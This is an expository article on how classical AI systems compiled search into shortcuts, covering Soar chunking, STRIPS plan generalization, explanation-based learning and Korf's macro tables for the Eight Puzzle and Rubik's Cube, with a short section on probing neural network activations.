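# Learned shortcuts in Soar, explanation-based learning and macro-operator research, and what they imply for neural networks

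## Background: problem solving by search, and shortcuts learned from it

A compiled shortcut is a stored rule, a stored sequence of moves or a neural network computation that directly produces a result that once took step-by-step problem solving. From the 1970s to the 1990s, artificial intelligence researchers built programs that made their own shortcuts. These programs solved problems by trying out possible actions, then stored what they found to avoid repeating the work. Some stored macro-operators, which are sequences of actions that can be used as single actions. Others used explanation-based learning (EBL), which draws a general rule from one example by explaining why the example works. Soar, which Allen Newell, Paul Rosenbloom and John Laird developed from 1982, came to add a new rule to its memory whenever it had worked out a decision that its existing rules left open.

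Neural networks also immediately answer questions that a person would work through in steps, and it is often unclear how they do it. The older programs are a good place to start because their builders could read and compare the original reasoning and the shortcut.

### States, operators and search

The Eight Puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one empty square, the blank, on a three-by-three board. A player slides neighbouring tiles into the blank until the tiles are in a given order. Each arrangement of the board is a state. An operator is an action that turns one state into another, here by sliding one tile. The states and operators together make up a problem space. Searching it means applying operators, starting from the initial state, until some sequence of them reaches the goal.

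The 8-puzzle's eight tiles and one blank can fill its nine squares in 362,880 ways, but legal moves from any one arrangement reach only half of them. *Full State-Space Visualisation of the 8-Puzzle* (Frank and Kawanishi, 2026) presents all 181,440 reachable states and the 241,920 links between them as an interactive map for students.

The number of states is only part of the difficulty, because a search program has no map of them and has to build paths move by move. The number of paths grows much faster than the number of states. The blank has two possible moves from a corner, three from an edge and four from the centre. Starting from a corner, there are 2 sequences of one move, 6 of two, 16 of three, 48 of four and 128 of five. The count increases eightfold with every two further moves. In *Prediction of Regular Search Tree Growth by Spectral Analysis*, Edelkamp used this pattern to derive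 the puzzle's exact long-run branching factor, the average number by which each extra move multiplies the paths. It is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

Growth of this kind is exponential in the length of the solution. Breadth-first search, for example, examines everything one move away, then everything two moves away, and so on. If the branching factor is b and the solution lies d moves deep, the search generates b + b² + b³ + … + bᵈ nodes in the worst case (Korf, 1985, *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*), where a node is a state as reached by one particular path. The last term is larger than all the others combined. A random Eight Puzzle takes about 22 moves to solve, and Russell and Norvig, in *Solving Problems by Searching*, round the branching factor to 3, which gives 3²², or about 31 billion nodes. The rounding matters a good deal at this depth, since using Edelkamp's figure instead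 of 3 gives about 8.6 billion.

Nearly all of those paths pass repeatedly through the same 181,440 states, so a search is still feasible if the program remembers which states it has visited. This quickly becomes impractical as puzzles get larger. The Fifteen Puzzle, on a four-by-four board, has about 10¹³ reachable states, and the Twenty-Four Puzzle has about 10²⁵.

Knowledge about the problem helps far more than memory does. A heuristic is a quickly computed estimate of how far a state is from the goal. One heuristic for the Eight Puzzle adds up how many squares each tile is from its proper place. The A* algorithm always extends the path with the smallest total of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. Russell and Norvig compared A* with iterative deepening, an unguided method that searches to depth one, then starts again and searches to depth two, and so on, averaging over 100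 puzzles for each solution length.

| Moves in the solution | Nodes generated without guidance | Nodes generated by A* with the distance heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 112 | 12 |
| 6 | 680 | 18 |
| 8 | 6,384 | 25 |
| 10 | 47,127 | 39 |

Even at 24 moves, A* with this heuristic generated only 1,641 nodes on average.

Here a person supplied the knowledge. A program might instead learn it from its own past searches. For the Eight Puzzle, it could simply store the best move for each of the 181,440 states and look it up, but this is impossible with 10²⁵ states. A useful shortcut therefore has to cover many states at once, so it must ignore most differences between them. Many of the problems with compiled shortcuts come from the choice of which differences to ignore.

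### Rules, working memory and matching

Soar and many of its contemporaries stored their knowledge as production rules. A production rule is an if-then rule that fires when its conditions match the contents of working memory, which describes the current situation.

The Soar manual uses an example with three blocks, A, B and C, side by side on a table. Working memory holds the scene as separate facts: B1 is a block, B1 has the name A, B1 is on top of T1, T1 is a table, and so on. B1 and T1 are internal labels with no meaning of their own. One possible rule for this task proposes moving block x onto block y if x and y are different blocks and both are clear. Here x and y are variables that can stand for any block. Soar matches the rule by finding every way of filling in the variables that makes all the conditions true. With three clear blocks there are six ways (A onto B, A onto C, B onto A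 and so on), so the rule fires six times and proposes six operators.

Rules can test facts that other rules produce. In this example, one rule marks a block as clear if working memory shows nothing on top of it. Soar withdraws the mark as soon as another block is placed on top.

Matching a rule takes computation even if the rule doesn't fire. With three blocks, a naive matcher would test nine pairs to find the six that pass. With thirty blocks it would test 900 pairs, or 27,000 triples if the rule mentioned a third block. Practical matchers are more efficient, but they still have this problem. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, gives the increasing computation required for matching as the reason Soar keeps its long-term store of facts outside working memory.

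### How Soar makes a decision

In a simple rule-based system, each rule is a candidate action, and the system picks one matching rule to fire. In Soar, by contrast, some rules propose operators, others evaluate the proposals, and a third group carries out the operator Soar selects. All matching rules fire in parallel, and no single rule determines which operator is selected.

One pass through this process is a decision cycle. New information from outside enters working memory. Rules then fire in waves, first filling in the description of the situation, then proposing operators, then ranking them. The rankings are preferences, such as that one operator is better than another, or that Soar should reject a third. When no more rules match, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select an operator. The rules for that operator change the state, Soar sends any commands to the outside world, and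 the cycle starts again.

Sometimes the rules do not determine what to do next. Soar's builders call this an impasse, and it has three main forms. The rules may propose no operator at all. They may propose several without settling which is best. Or Soar may have selected an operator that no rule can carry out. In each case Soar opens a subgoal, a separate piece of problem solving with the sole purpose of resolving the impasse. (Newer texts prefer the word "substate"; Laird notes that both words have named the same structure.)

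In *SOAR*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) illustrate this with the Eight Puzzle. If the blank is in the middle of the bottom row, a tile can slide into it from the left, right or above, and no rule ranks the three moves. Soar opens a subgoal to choose between them. The whole decision cycle is available inside the subgoal, so rules can try each move on an imagined board and evaluate the new position, perhaps by counting the tiles in place. If the evaluation reaches an impasse, Soar opens another subgoal below the first. Eventually a rule creates a preference for, say, the tile on the right, and this preference is the subgoal's result. The fixed procedure can then select that move in the original state, which ends the impasse, and Soar deletes everything in the subgoal except the result.

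Without learning, Soar would have to repeat all this the next time the same choice came up. With learning switched on, it summarizes the subgoal's work in a new rule, called a chunk, which ties the result directly to the features of the original situation that led to it. When those features come up again, the chunk fires along with the other rules, so there is no impasse and Soar doesn't have to imagine any boards.

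### Where the idea of storing solutions came from

The idea of combining single operators into larger ones is older than Soar. Ellman (1987), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, traces it to a 1968 paper by Saul Amarel on the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle. He counts STRIPS (1972), a robot planner, among the first programs to implement something like it. STRIPS stored generalized versions of its plans for use in later planning.

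The word "chunk" came from psychology, where George Miller used it in 1956 in his work on the limits of human memory. Newell and Rosenbloom used it to explain the power law of practice, a regularity in human skill. The law states that the time T a person takes on the Nth attempt at a task is T = B × N⁻ᵃ, where B is the time taken at the first attempt and a measures how quickly practice reduces the time. With a = 0.3, for example, a tenfold increase in practice halves the time, so going from the first attempt to the tenth brings the same proportional gain as going from the 10,000th to the 100,000th. Psychologists had known the pattern since 1926. Newell and Rosenbloom's explanation appears in "Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice", the first paper in a symposium volume edited by Anderson (1981).

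Their explanation was that people store patterns they have met as chunks and later handle each chunk as a unit. Small patterns recur often, so the first chunks help at once. Large ones recur seldom, so later chunks help less and less. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, tested the idea on an experiment with ten lights and ten buttons, in which a person presses the buttons matching the lights that are on. There are 1,023 possible patterns, and human times in the task had followed a power law over more than 75,000 trials. A simulation of 72,633 trials, in which the model joined patterns it had handled one after the other, produced a curve of the same form. To get this curve, Rosenbloom and Newell let the model learn at only one opportunity in a hundred, because a model that formed a chunk at every opportunity would have mastered the whole task within three or four passes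 through the patterns, far faster than any person.

Evans, Brown, Mewhort and Heathcote have since questioned the law in *Refining the Law of Practice*. They compared several candidate curves and found that a different one, a delayed exponential, did better in a clear majority of the experimental tasks. This is a problem for the psychology, but a program can benefit from stored solutions whatever curve human practice follows.

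Explanation-based learning developed in the same years. Gerald DeJong published his first paper on it in 1981, and Tom Mitchell set out his general approach in 1983. Both wanted programs that could learn from a single example, where the usual methods compared many. Ellman illustrates this with the card game hearts, in which players try not to win tricks that contain hearts. A student watches a teacher follow an eight of hearts with the seven, although the teacher also holds the queen, the four and the two. The student reasons that the seven is the highest heart certain to lose the trick, and that it is useful to get rid of high cards while this is safe. This reasoning doesn't depend on the score or on this being the fourth trick, so the student can drop both details and keep the general rule that, when a trick contains hearts, a player should play the highest legal card that is sure to lose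 it. The knowledge behind such an explanation (the rules of the game, and what makes a card dangerous) is called the domain theory. Ellman remarks in passing that the field took people's ability to learn this way for granted and cited no experiment to show it.

Research on Soar joined these lines of work in the mid-1980s. In *Towards Chunking as a General Learning Mechanism*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1984) reported chunking on the Eight Puzzle, tic-tac-toe and part of R1, a program that configured computers for customers' orders. Soar improved with practice on these tasks, and some of what it learned carried over to new situations.

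### Neural networks, probes and interventions

A neural network stores its knowledge very differently, as numerical weights in a large mathematical function. The function passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes the rules, and there is no working memory where a researcher could look up "B1 is on top of T1".

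A network that has learned to play the Eight Puzzle might choose its moves by a learned heuristic, which maps features of the board to a move without comparing alternatives. Or it might search internally, representing possible future steps and using them to choose. Researchers may not be able to tell which from the moves alone, so they look at the activations.

One tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given fact from the activations. A researcher might run the network on thousands of boards and train a probe to predict from one layer's activations where the blank will be two moves later. If the probe succeeds on new boards, those activations contain the information. The network may still not use it, because activations contain plenty of information that has no effect on the output. The probe may also have computed the answer itself from the layout of the board.

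To find out whether the information affects the network's move, the researcher has to intervene by altering the activations, for instance so that they indicate a different future square, and check whether the move changes as predicted. If it does, that activity has some influence on the choice. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, but the altered activations may be unlike any that a real board produces, or the change may have disturbed something else in the network. If the move doesn't change, another part of the network may have supplied the same information.

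### Three questions about any shortcut

A compiled shortcut should, first of all, be correct where it applies. A rule is overgeneral if it ignores too much of the situation and fires where the original reasoning would not have given its result. If it ignores too little, it is overspecific and fails to fire in some situations where it would have been correct. As early as 1987, Newell and colleagues listed recovery from overgeneralization among the major abilities that Soar still lacked.

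A shortcut can slow the program down overall, because every rule in memory adds to the work of matching, even on the many occasions when it does not fire. If a chunk saves a long search but applies only once in ten thousand decisions, testing it may take more computation than the chunk saves.

The third question is whether anyone can see what the shortcut depends on. People can read the conditions of a Soar chunk, although the subgoal that justified them is gone. They can also read a network's weights, but these are not written as conditions. A shortcut can do well on the first two questions and still do badly on this one. For example, a complete table of best moves for the Eight Puzzle would be right in all 181,440 states and very quick to consult, but it would not include the reason for any move.

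## How a solved problem is turned into a rule

Soar usually does more work in a subgoal than the result requires. It may try moves that lead nowhere or compute facts that no later rule uses. To make a useful chunk, Soar has to separate out the steps that produced the result. It can do this because it keeps a trace of the rules that fired in the subgoal and the facts each rule tested and created.

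### Tracing a result back to its conditions

Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) show the procedure on a small schematic case in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*. Working memory contains six objects, A to F, when the subgoal opens. Four rules then fire in the subgoal. The first tests A and B and creates G. Together, the second and third test C, D, E and F and create H and I. The fourth tests H and I and creates J, which is the subgoal's result.

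Soar builds the chunk backwards from J:

1. J becomes the action of the new rule.
2. Soar looks up which firing created J. It was the fourth, which tested H and I.
3. H and I exist only inside the subgoal, so they are no use as conditions for a rule that should make the subgoal unnecessary. Soar looks up the firings that created them, which are the second and third.
4. These firings tested C, D, E and F, all of which existed before the subgoal opened. The four objects become the conditions, and the search stops.

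The chunk is C & D & E & F → J, and this way of finding its conditions is called backtracing. A and B do not appear in the chunk because the rule that tested them in the subgoal created only G, and J did not depend on G.

The letters stand for descriptions of particular objects, and a rule about one particular block would be useless in a scene with other blocks. In the last step, Soar therefore replaces the internal labels of objects with variables. The original algorithm replaced every occurrence of the same label with the same variable and left fixed values, such as a colour or a number, unchanged.

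Chunking adds rules without deleting or changing existing ones, so the rules that solved the subgoal are still there for situations the chunk does not cover.

### A chunk for the Eight Puzzle

In the earlier Eight Puzzle example, the blank is in the middle of the bottom row and Soar has three moves to choose from. Suppose the tile to the right of the blank is the 6, and its goal square is the bottom middle. Suppose also that Soar evaluates simulated moves with a single rule, which prefers any move that puts a tile on its goal square. Soar simulates all three moves, and the rule fires for the one that moves the 6.

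Backtracing starts from this preference. The rule behind it tested two facts: the 6 is in the bottom middle on the imagined board, and the 6 is in the bottom middle in the goal. The goal existed before the subgoal did, so the second fact becomes a condition as it stands. The first fact exists only on the imagined board. It came from the rule for carrying out a slide, which tested where the blank and the 6 were on the real board. With variables for the tile and the two squares, the chunk says:

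*If a proposed move slides tile t from square a to square b, and t is on a, and the blank is on b, and the goal has t on b, then prefer that move.*

The chunk omits the positions of the other seven tiles, which is why it applies so widely. For a particular tile and pair of squares, the other seven tiles have 2,520 reachable arrangements, and the chunk applies to all of them. Its variables extend it to other tiles and squares. If the goal has the blank in the centre, the chunk applies in 50,400 of the puzzle's 181,440 reachable states, or 28%.

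The chunk also leaves out the two other moves that Soar simulated, because the preference did not depend on them. If Soar had instead scored each move and preferred the highest-scoring one, the preference would have depended on all three scores, and the chunk would have needed conditions on all three tiles. So two subgoals can reach the same result but produce chunks of very different generality.

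The chunk is no more reliable than the rule it came from. Solving an Eight Puzzle often involves moving a tile off its goal square temporarily so that other tiles can pass, so putting a tile in its place is sometimes a mistake. Without the chunk, Soar would have made the same mistake, but more slowly, because it would have simulated the moves first.

### Which details can become variables: STRIPS

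Replacing particular objects with variables can make a rule too narrow or too broad. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had met this problem more than a decade earlier while working on the robot planner STRIPS. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) explain it in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* with the example of a robot that has to fetch a box from the next room.

The robot is in room R1, Box1 is in room R2, and door D1 connects the rooms. Each STRIPS operator has preconditions, a list of facts it adds to the description of the world, and a list of facts it deletes. STRIPS finds a two-step plan in which the robot goes through D1 from R1 to R2, then pushes Box1 through D1 from R2 to R1.

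The simplest way to generalize this plan is to replace each name with one variable throughout. The robot then goes through some door from a first room to a second, and pushes some object back through the same door into the first room. This plan is too narrow, because neither operator requires the object to end up where the robot started. The same two steps could also take a box on to a third room. The simple method can also produce a plan that is too broad. Suppose the second step used a special operator that only pushes boxes from R2 to R1. If a variable replaced R2 in the first step, the plan would let the robot walk into some other room, where the second step is impossible.

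STRIPS avoided both errors by recording why each step was possible. It stored the plan in a triangle table, where each step has a row showing the source of the facts it depends on.

| | Facts from the starting situation | Facts added by step 1 | Facts added by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Step 1:** go through D1 from R1 to R2 | The robot is in R1; D1 connects R1 to R2 | | |
| **Step 2:** push Box1 through D1 from R2 to R1 | Box1 is in R2; D1 connects R1 to R2; connections run both ways | The robot is in R2 | |
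| **After the plan** | | (deleted by step 2) | The robot is in R1; Box1 is in R1 |

To generalize the table, STRIPS first replaced each mention of a name in the facts about the starting situation with a separate parameter. Five names (the robot, Box1, D1, R1 and R2) appeared ten times in all, so this produced ten parameters and made the table far too general. STRIPS then repeated its original proofs that each step's preconditions held, using the same facts in the same way. Wherever a proof only worked if two parameters were equal, STRIPS merged them.

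The proof for the first step requires the thing that moves to be the robot and the door to lead out of the robot's room. The proof for the second requires the robot to have arrived in the room that contains the object and the next door to lead out of that room. That leaves six parameters: two doors, three rooms and one object. The third room can be the first room or a different one.

This procedure still had a flaw. Fikes and colleagues describe a plan for pushing one box to one place and a second box to another. Once the plan was generalized, STRIPS could use the same box for both and would then conclude that the box ended up in two places at once. The researchers fixed this by adding a condition to the table, so that the first box stays where the robot left it only if the second box is a different one.

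The table also made it possible to use parts of a plan. The robot can start at step 3, for example, if all the facts that step 3 and the later steps require are already true, except for those that these steps will supply. The facts that must already be true lie in a rectangle in the lower left of the table, which Fikes and colleagues call a kernel. While the robot was acting, a program called PLANEX checked the kernels from the end of the plan backwards and carried out the step belonging to the first one that was true. The robot could therefore skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. If the robot found a locked door between the second and third rooms of its route, PLANEX might fill in the parameters differently and send it through a fourth room.

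### Explanation-based generalization

STRIPS could only generalize plans. By the mid-1980s several programs were generalizing other kinds of reasoning in a similar way, and *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) proposed a single method, EBG, to cover them. EBG takes four inputs. In the paper's main example, a program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another.

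- The **goal concept** is what the program should learn to recognize. It is safe to stack x on y if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y.
- The **training example** is a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, which stands on a blue end table.
- The **domain theory** contains the rules for explaining the example. An object's weight is its volume times its density, one object is lighter than another if it weighs less, and an end table weighs 5 by default.
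- The **operationality criterion** sets the terms in which the program must express what it learns. Here it allows the features that describe examples, such as volume and density, and a few easy tests, such as whether one number is less than another.

Without the last input, there would be nothing to learn. The program already has a correct definition of "safe to stack", but it lacks one that it can check directly against the objects in front of it.

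In the first step, the program explains the example by proving that it fits the goal concept. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the table weighs 5. The box is therefore lighter, which makes it safe to stack on the table. The proof uses the box's volume and density and the fact that the other object is an end table, but not the colours.

The second step is to generalize. The proof shows that volume and density matter, but not which other values would do. If the program kept the values 1 and 0.1, the rule would cover only boxes of exactly that size and density. If it allowed any values at all, the rule would approve of stacking a solid lead safe on the table. So the program goes back through the proof from the conclusion, and works out for each step what would be enough to make it succeed:

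1. It is safe to stack x on y if x is lighter than y.
2. x is lighter than y if x weighs w₁, y weighs w₂ and w₁ < w₂.
3. x weighs v × d if its volume is v and its density is d, and y weighs 5 if it is an end table.

Combining these gives the learned rule: if x has volume v and density d, v × d < 5, and y is an end table, then it is safe to stack x on y. This backward pass is called regression (unrelated to the statistical method of the same name).

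The program has found an exact inequality from a single box. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a program that looked for features shared by many examples would have to consider a vast number of simpler features before it came to the product of volume and density. But the new rule is much narrower than the goal concept. It doesn't apply to sturdy objects in general, or to any furniture except end tables. Each further kind of case needs its own example and explanation.

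The rule also depends on the domain theory being right. If an end table weighs 2, the rule will wrongly allow a box that weighs 4 to be stacked on it. The theory can even contradict itself, because the program could calculate a weight other than 5 if it were given the table's volume and density. Mitchell and colleagues treat inconsistency as one of three ways a theory can be imperfect. A theory can also be incomplete, like theories of the stock market, or require too much computation to use. The rules of chess determine whether any opening move is good, but no program could work through the proof.

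A program can use the same method to learn when a step in a search is worth taking. LEX2, a program that solved integrals, learned from examples such as ∫7x² dx, which it solved by moving the 7 outside the integral and then integrating x². Regression through these two operators shows that they will solve any integral of the form ∫r₁xʳ² dx in which r₂ is not −1. The program didn't need to see an integral on which the method fails, because the exception is part of the second operator's definition. The usual formula for integrating a power divides by zero when the exponent is −1. Steven Minton's program for board games learned in a similar way. In Go-Moku, where the aim is to get five X's in a row, it worked back from a won game to three X's with one blank space on one side and two on the other, a position that already guarantees the win.

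In *A Domain Independent Explanation-Based Generalizer*, Mooney and Bennett rewrote the STRIPS procedure and EBG in a common form, alongside their own algorithm, EGGS, and concluded that all three compute the same thing. An explanation consists of steps, with the conclusion of one serving as a premise of the next. Each algorithm looks for the most general version of every step that still lets these conclusions match the premises they supply.

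The methods differ in their bookkeeping. STRIPS updates the whole explanation after every joint, while EGGS collects the changes and makes them all at the end. For an explanation with e joints and p statements, EGGS therefore needs roughly e + p substitutions, compared with e × p for STRIPS. EBG turned out to need a forward pass after its backward pass, because the backward pass gives the right conditions but doesn't always give the conclusion in its general form.

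One of Mooney and Bennett's examples shows how much a generalization can differ from the case that prompted it. An engineer uses three NOR gates to build a circuit that computes (a or b) and (c or d). The proof that the circuit works relies only on the fact that negating two expressions, joining them with "or" and negating the result is the same as joining the originals with "and". It doesn't depend on the two expressions being "or" expressions, so the generalized design also covers a circuit that combines four signals with "and", using two NAND gates and a NOR gate. Simply replacing a, b, c and d with variables would not have covered this second circuit.

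A correct proof can contain more detail than a rule should. In another example, a program reads a story about Stan, who insures his warehouse, burns it down and collects $100,000. The proof has to include the fact that the building is a warehouse, because the program uses it to infer that Stan could burn the building. But a general account of insurance fraud shouldn't be limited to warehouses, so the program has an additional rule that removes facts used only to establish what class a thing belongs to.

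### How the method fits Soar

Soar's developers had developed chunking independently of EBG. Rosenbloom and Laird (1986), in *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar*, worked out how EBG corresponds to chunking, implemented several of the EBG tasks in Soar, and described the two methods as similar but not the same. By 1990 Tambe and colleagues were calling chunking a form of explanation-based learning. The parts correspond roughly as follows.

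| In EBG | In the stacking example | In Soar |
|---|---|---|
| Goal concept | Safe to stack | A result that resolves the impasse |
| Training example | The box on the end table | The situation in which the impasse arose |
| Domain theory | Rules about weight | The problem space that Soar uses in the subgoal |
| Operationality criterion | Features that describe examples | Facts that existed before the subgoal opened |
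| Explanation | The proof that the box is lighter | The trace of rule firings that led to the result |

In EBG, a person decides what the program should learn and supplies all four inputs. Soar doesn't need this help, because each impasse gives it a problem to solve, and it then generalizes the result. Mitchell and colleagues considered the choice of learning tasks an open problem for EBG and cited Soar as a system that already set its own.

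The methods also generalize differently. EBG takes the conditions from the general rules in the domain theory. The original version of chunking took them from the trace of one case and then replaced the labels with variables. Because it used the same variable for every occurrence of a label, it could make the same mistake as the simple generalization of the robot's plan, which required the box to go back to the room the robot had come from. According to the current Soar manual, a newer explanation-based algorithm has improved the generality and correctness of chunks.

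### Does such a program learn anything new?

In one sense EBG adds no new knowledge, because every rule it produces follows from the domain theory. Mitchell and colleagues accept this but call it somewhat misleading. By the same reasoning, someone who has just been told the rules of chess already knows the best strategy, because it follows from the rules, yet most players would say they still had something to learn.

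In 1988 Frank van Harmelen and Alan Bundy made a more specific objection: explanation-based learning amounts to partial evaluation, a technique for speeding up programs by doing part of their work before the input is known. Applied to the stacking problem, partial evaluation would expand the definition of "lighter" in every way the domain theory allows. The weight of each object can come either from its volume and density or from the default for end tables, which makes four combinations. One is impossible because it would require 5 to be less than 5. The other three are finished rules, and they include the rule learned from the red box, so partial evaluation can produce that rule without the box as an example.

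The example is useful in practice because it selects the rules worth having. Mitchell and colleagues had already noted that a program that expanded the definition of a cup without examples would design every possible kind of cup, most of which nobody will ever make. Partial evaluation can therefore need an enormous amount of memory. *Lazy Partial Evaluation* (1992) proposed a compromise that waits for examples, as EBG does, but also generalizes and stores the work spent on failed proofs. The stored results are then equivalent to the original definition and can replace it, whereas EBG only adds rules alongside it.

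Van Harmelen and Bundy are still right on the logical point. If the program fully accepts its domain theory from the start, it gains only speed on the kinds of case it has met.

Rosenbloom and Aasman, in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, replied in 1990 that a domain theory can also contain things the program does not yet believe. If a program is told that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded, it can explain this by combining "dolphins are mammals" with "mammals are warm-blooded", even if it previously took dolphins for fish. It could have constructed this explanation at any time, but it had no reason to accept it until it was told about Fred. Partial evaluation would have produced the same explanation along with many others, but would have given no grounds for choosing between them.

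Soar uses two separate problem spaces to turn a solved problem into a rule. The subgoal's problem space can generate every possible structure, but Soar doesn't treat any of them as true. The chunk belongs to the problem space of the goal above, where Soar treats whatever it retrieves as true, so learning a chunk leads Soar to accept a structure that was previously only a possibility.

Rosenbloom and Aasman demonstrated this on a task in which Soar had to learn what makes an object "good". The correct answer was that an object is good if it is mobile, whatever its shape and size.

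1. The first good object was wheeled, square and large. Soar listed each property with the broader classes above it (wheeled, mobile, any; square, regular, polygon, any; large, any) and memorized the whole list as the possible definitions.
2. The second good object was a large ellipse on tracks. Soar learned to reject "wheeled", "square", "regular" and "polygon", because the new object was none of these. For mobility, "mobile" and "any" remained.
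3. The third object was a large, stationary rectangle, and it was not good. It failed to fit the remaining definitions only in its mobility, so Soar rejected "any" there and was left with "mobile".

All three objects were large, so Soar still couldn't tell whether size mattered. But the examples had let it rule out several definitions that its domain theory allowed.

This is a good reply to the claim that examples are never necessary, but chunking still only summarizes what other rules have done. The step beyond the evidence comes from rules that people wrote into the domain theory, which determine the classes Soar considers and the policy of rejecting a class after a single mismatch. Rosenbloom and Aasman accept that the theory must be restricted to plausible explanations. With a theory that could explain anything, Soar would treat whatever it was told as true.

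### A derivation for every rule

Programs that learn by comparing many examples have to go beyond their evidence, so they need a built-in preference for some generalizations over others. This preference is often hidden in the choice of vocabulary or in the learning procedure. Ellman points out that in explanation-based learning it consists of statements about the subject, such as how much an end table weighs. An expert can read these statements and object to them before the program is given any examples.

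The same statements reappear in the explanation of each learned rule. Someone who wonders why the stacking rule has a limit of 5 can trace the proof back to the default weight of an end table. If that default is wrong, only the rules whose proofs used it are suspect. If a rule gives a wrong answer, either the domain theory contained a false statement or the program made an error when it generalized the proof. A program that has only compared examples can list the cases that agree with its rule, but it has no proof to check.

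A derivation supports its conclusion less when the domain theory contains things that the program didn't believe. The trace for "dolphins are mammals" shows how Soar built the statement, but Soar could have built "dolphins are fish" the same way. The only evidence that dolphins are mammals is the remark about Fred.

The rule also doesn't include its derivation. C & D & E & F → J leaves out H and I, which connected the conditions to the result. Anyone who wants to check the chunk later also needs the trace, and current versions of Soar have an "explain" command for examining how a chunk was formed.

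## Macro-operators: stored sequences of moves

A macro-operator, or macro, stores a sequence of moves, whereas a Soar chunk often settles a single decision, such as which tile to slide next. STRIPS had reused its plans as macros, but these came from whatever problems people had given it, so it still had to search when none of them fit. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, set out to learn a complete set of macros that would let a program solve every instance of a puzzle without search.

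Korf's main example was Rubik's Cube. Anyone who tries to solve it one piece at a time soon has to move pieces that are already in place to get at the others, so a program that never undoes its progress gets stuck.

Heuristics don't help much either. Korf calculated the true distance to the goal for all 3,674,160 states of the smaller 2×2×2 cube and found an average of 8.76 turns. He compared these distances with four plausible estimates, such as the number of pieces in the right place. For almost every value of every estimate, the states with that value were about 8.76 turns away on average. The states estimated to be closest to the goal were slightly further away than the rest.

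Korf's solution was to let a macro disturb pieces that are already in place, as long as it restores them by the end and puts one more in place.

### The macro table

The Eight Puzzle shows how this works. In Korf's version, the goal has the blank in the centre and the tiles in clockwise order around it:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | blank | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 |

It is convenient to number the squares by the tiles that belong on them, so that square 4 is the middle right. The program places the blank first, then tile 1, tile 2 and so on up to tile 6. For each piece and each square where that piece might be, the table holds one macro. These are four of its entries:

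| Piece to place | Where it is now | Macro |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Square 5 | DR |
| Tile 1 | Square 2 | RDLU |
| Tile 2 | Square 3 | DLUR |
| Tile 3 | Square 4 | RDLLURDRUL |

The letters stand for right, down, left and up, the directions in which a tile slides into the blank. At most one tile can move in each direction, so the letter identifies the tile.

RDLU starts with the blank in the centre and tile 1 on square 2, one square to the right of its corner. The tile on square 8 slides right into the centre, and the tile in the corner slides down to square 8. Tile 1 can now slide left into the corner. The tile in the centre then moves up to square 2, which brings the blank back to the centre.

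The macro for tile 3 has to disturb tiles 1 and 2, which are already in place. Its first three moves bring a tile into the centre, push tile 1 down to square 8 and slide tile 2 into tile 1's corner. The fourth move empties the top right corner, and the fifth slides tile 3 up into it. The last five moves return tile 2, tile 1 and the blank to their places. Two other tiles end up on different squares, but the program hasn't placed those yet, so their positions don't matter.

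To solve a puzzle, the program finds the blank and runs the macro for the square it is on, then does the same for tile 1, tile 2 and so on. In Korf's 32-move example, tiles 3 and 4 are already in place when their turns come, so the program needs only five macros.

### Why a small table is enough

The program chooses the macro for tile 2 without looking at tiles 3 to 8. This works because of a property that Korf calls serial decomposability. Suppose a list of variables s₁, s₂, …, sₙ describes each state, in the order in which the program will set them. For the Eight Puzzle, s₁ is the position of the blank, s₂ is the position of tile 1, and so on. An operator f is serially decomposable if its effect on each variable depends only on that variable and the ones before it:

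f(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = (f₁(s₁), f₂(s₁, s₂), …, fₙ(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ))

Whether a move shifts tile 2 depends only on the positions of tile 2 and the blank. The Eight Puzzle therefore has the property as long as the blank comes first in the list.

When the blank and tile 1 are in place and tile 2 is on square 3, some sequence of moves solves the board, and so brings these three pieces to their goal squares. If the program applies the same sequence to another board where the three pieces start in the same positions, they will move exactly as before, wherever the other tiles are. One macro therefore works for all 360 reachable boards of this kind. The same argument applies to every entry in the table.

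The number of states is a product, while the number of macros is only a sum. The blank can be on any of nine squares, tile 1 on any of the remaining eight, and so on down to three squares for tile 6, which leaves no choice for the last two tiles. This gives 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 181,440 states. The table has 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 42 entries, and seven of these are for pieces that are already in place and need no macro, which leaves 35. The difference grows quickly with the size of the puzzle, as Korf's results show:

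| Puzzle | States | Macros | Average solution in moves | Longest solution in moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Puzzle | 181,440 | 35 | 39.78 | 64 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | about 10¹³ | 119 | 139.40 | 214 |
| 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube | 3,674,160 | 75 | 27.00 | 38 |
| 3×3×3 Rubik's Cube | about 4 × 10¹⁹ | 238 | 86.38 | 134 |

On Rubik's Cube, the effect of a turn on a piece depends only on that piece's position and orientation, so the program can place the pieces in any order. In the Towers of Hanoi, where a player moves disks between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, the smaller disks determine whether a larger one can move, so the program must place the disks in order from smallest to largest.

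Serial decomposability also depends on how the programmer describes the puzzle. If the variables in the Eight Puzzle were the squares and their values were the tiles on them, the effect of a move on one square would depend on what was on a neighboring square, and vice versa. No ordering of the squares would then make the puzzle serially decomposable.

### Finding the macros

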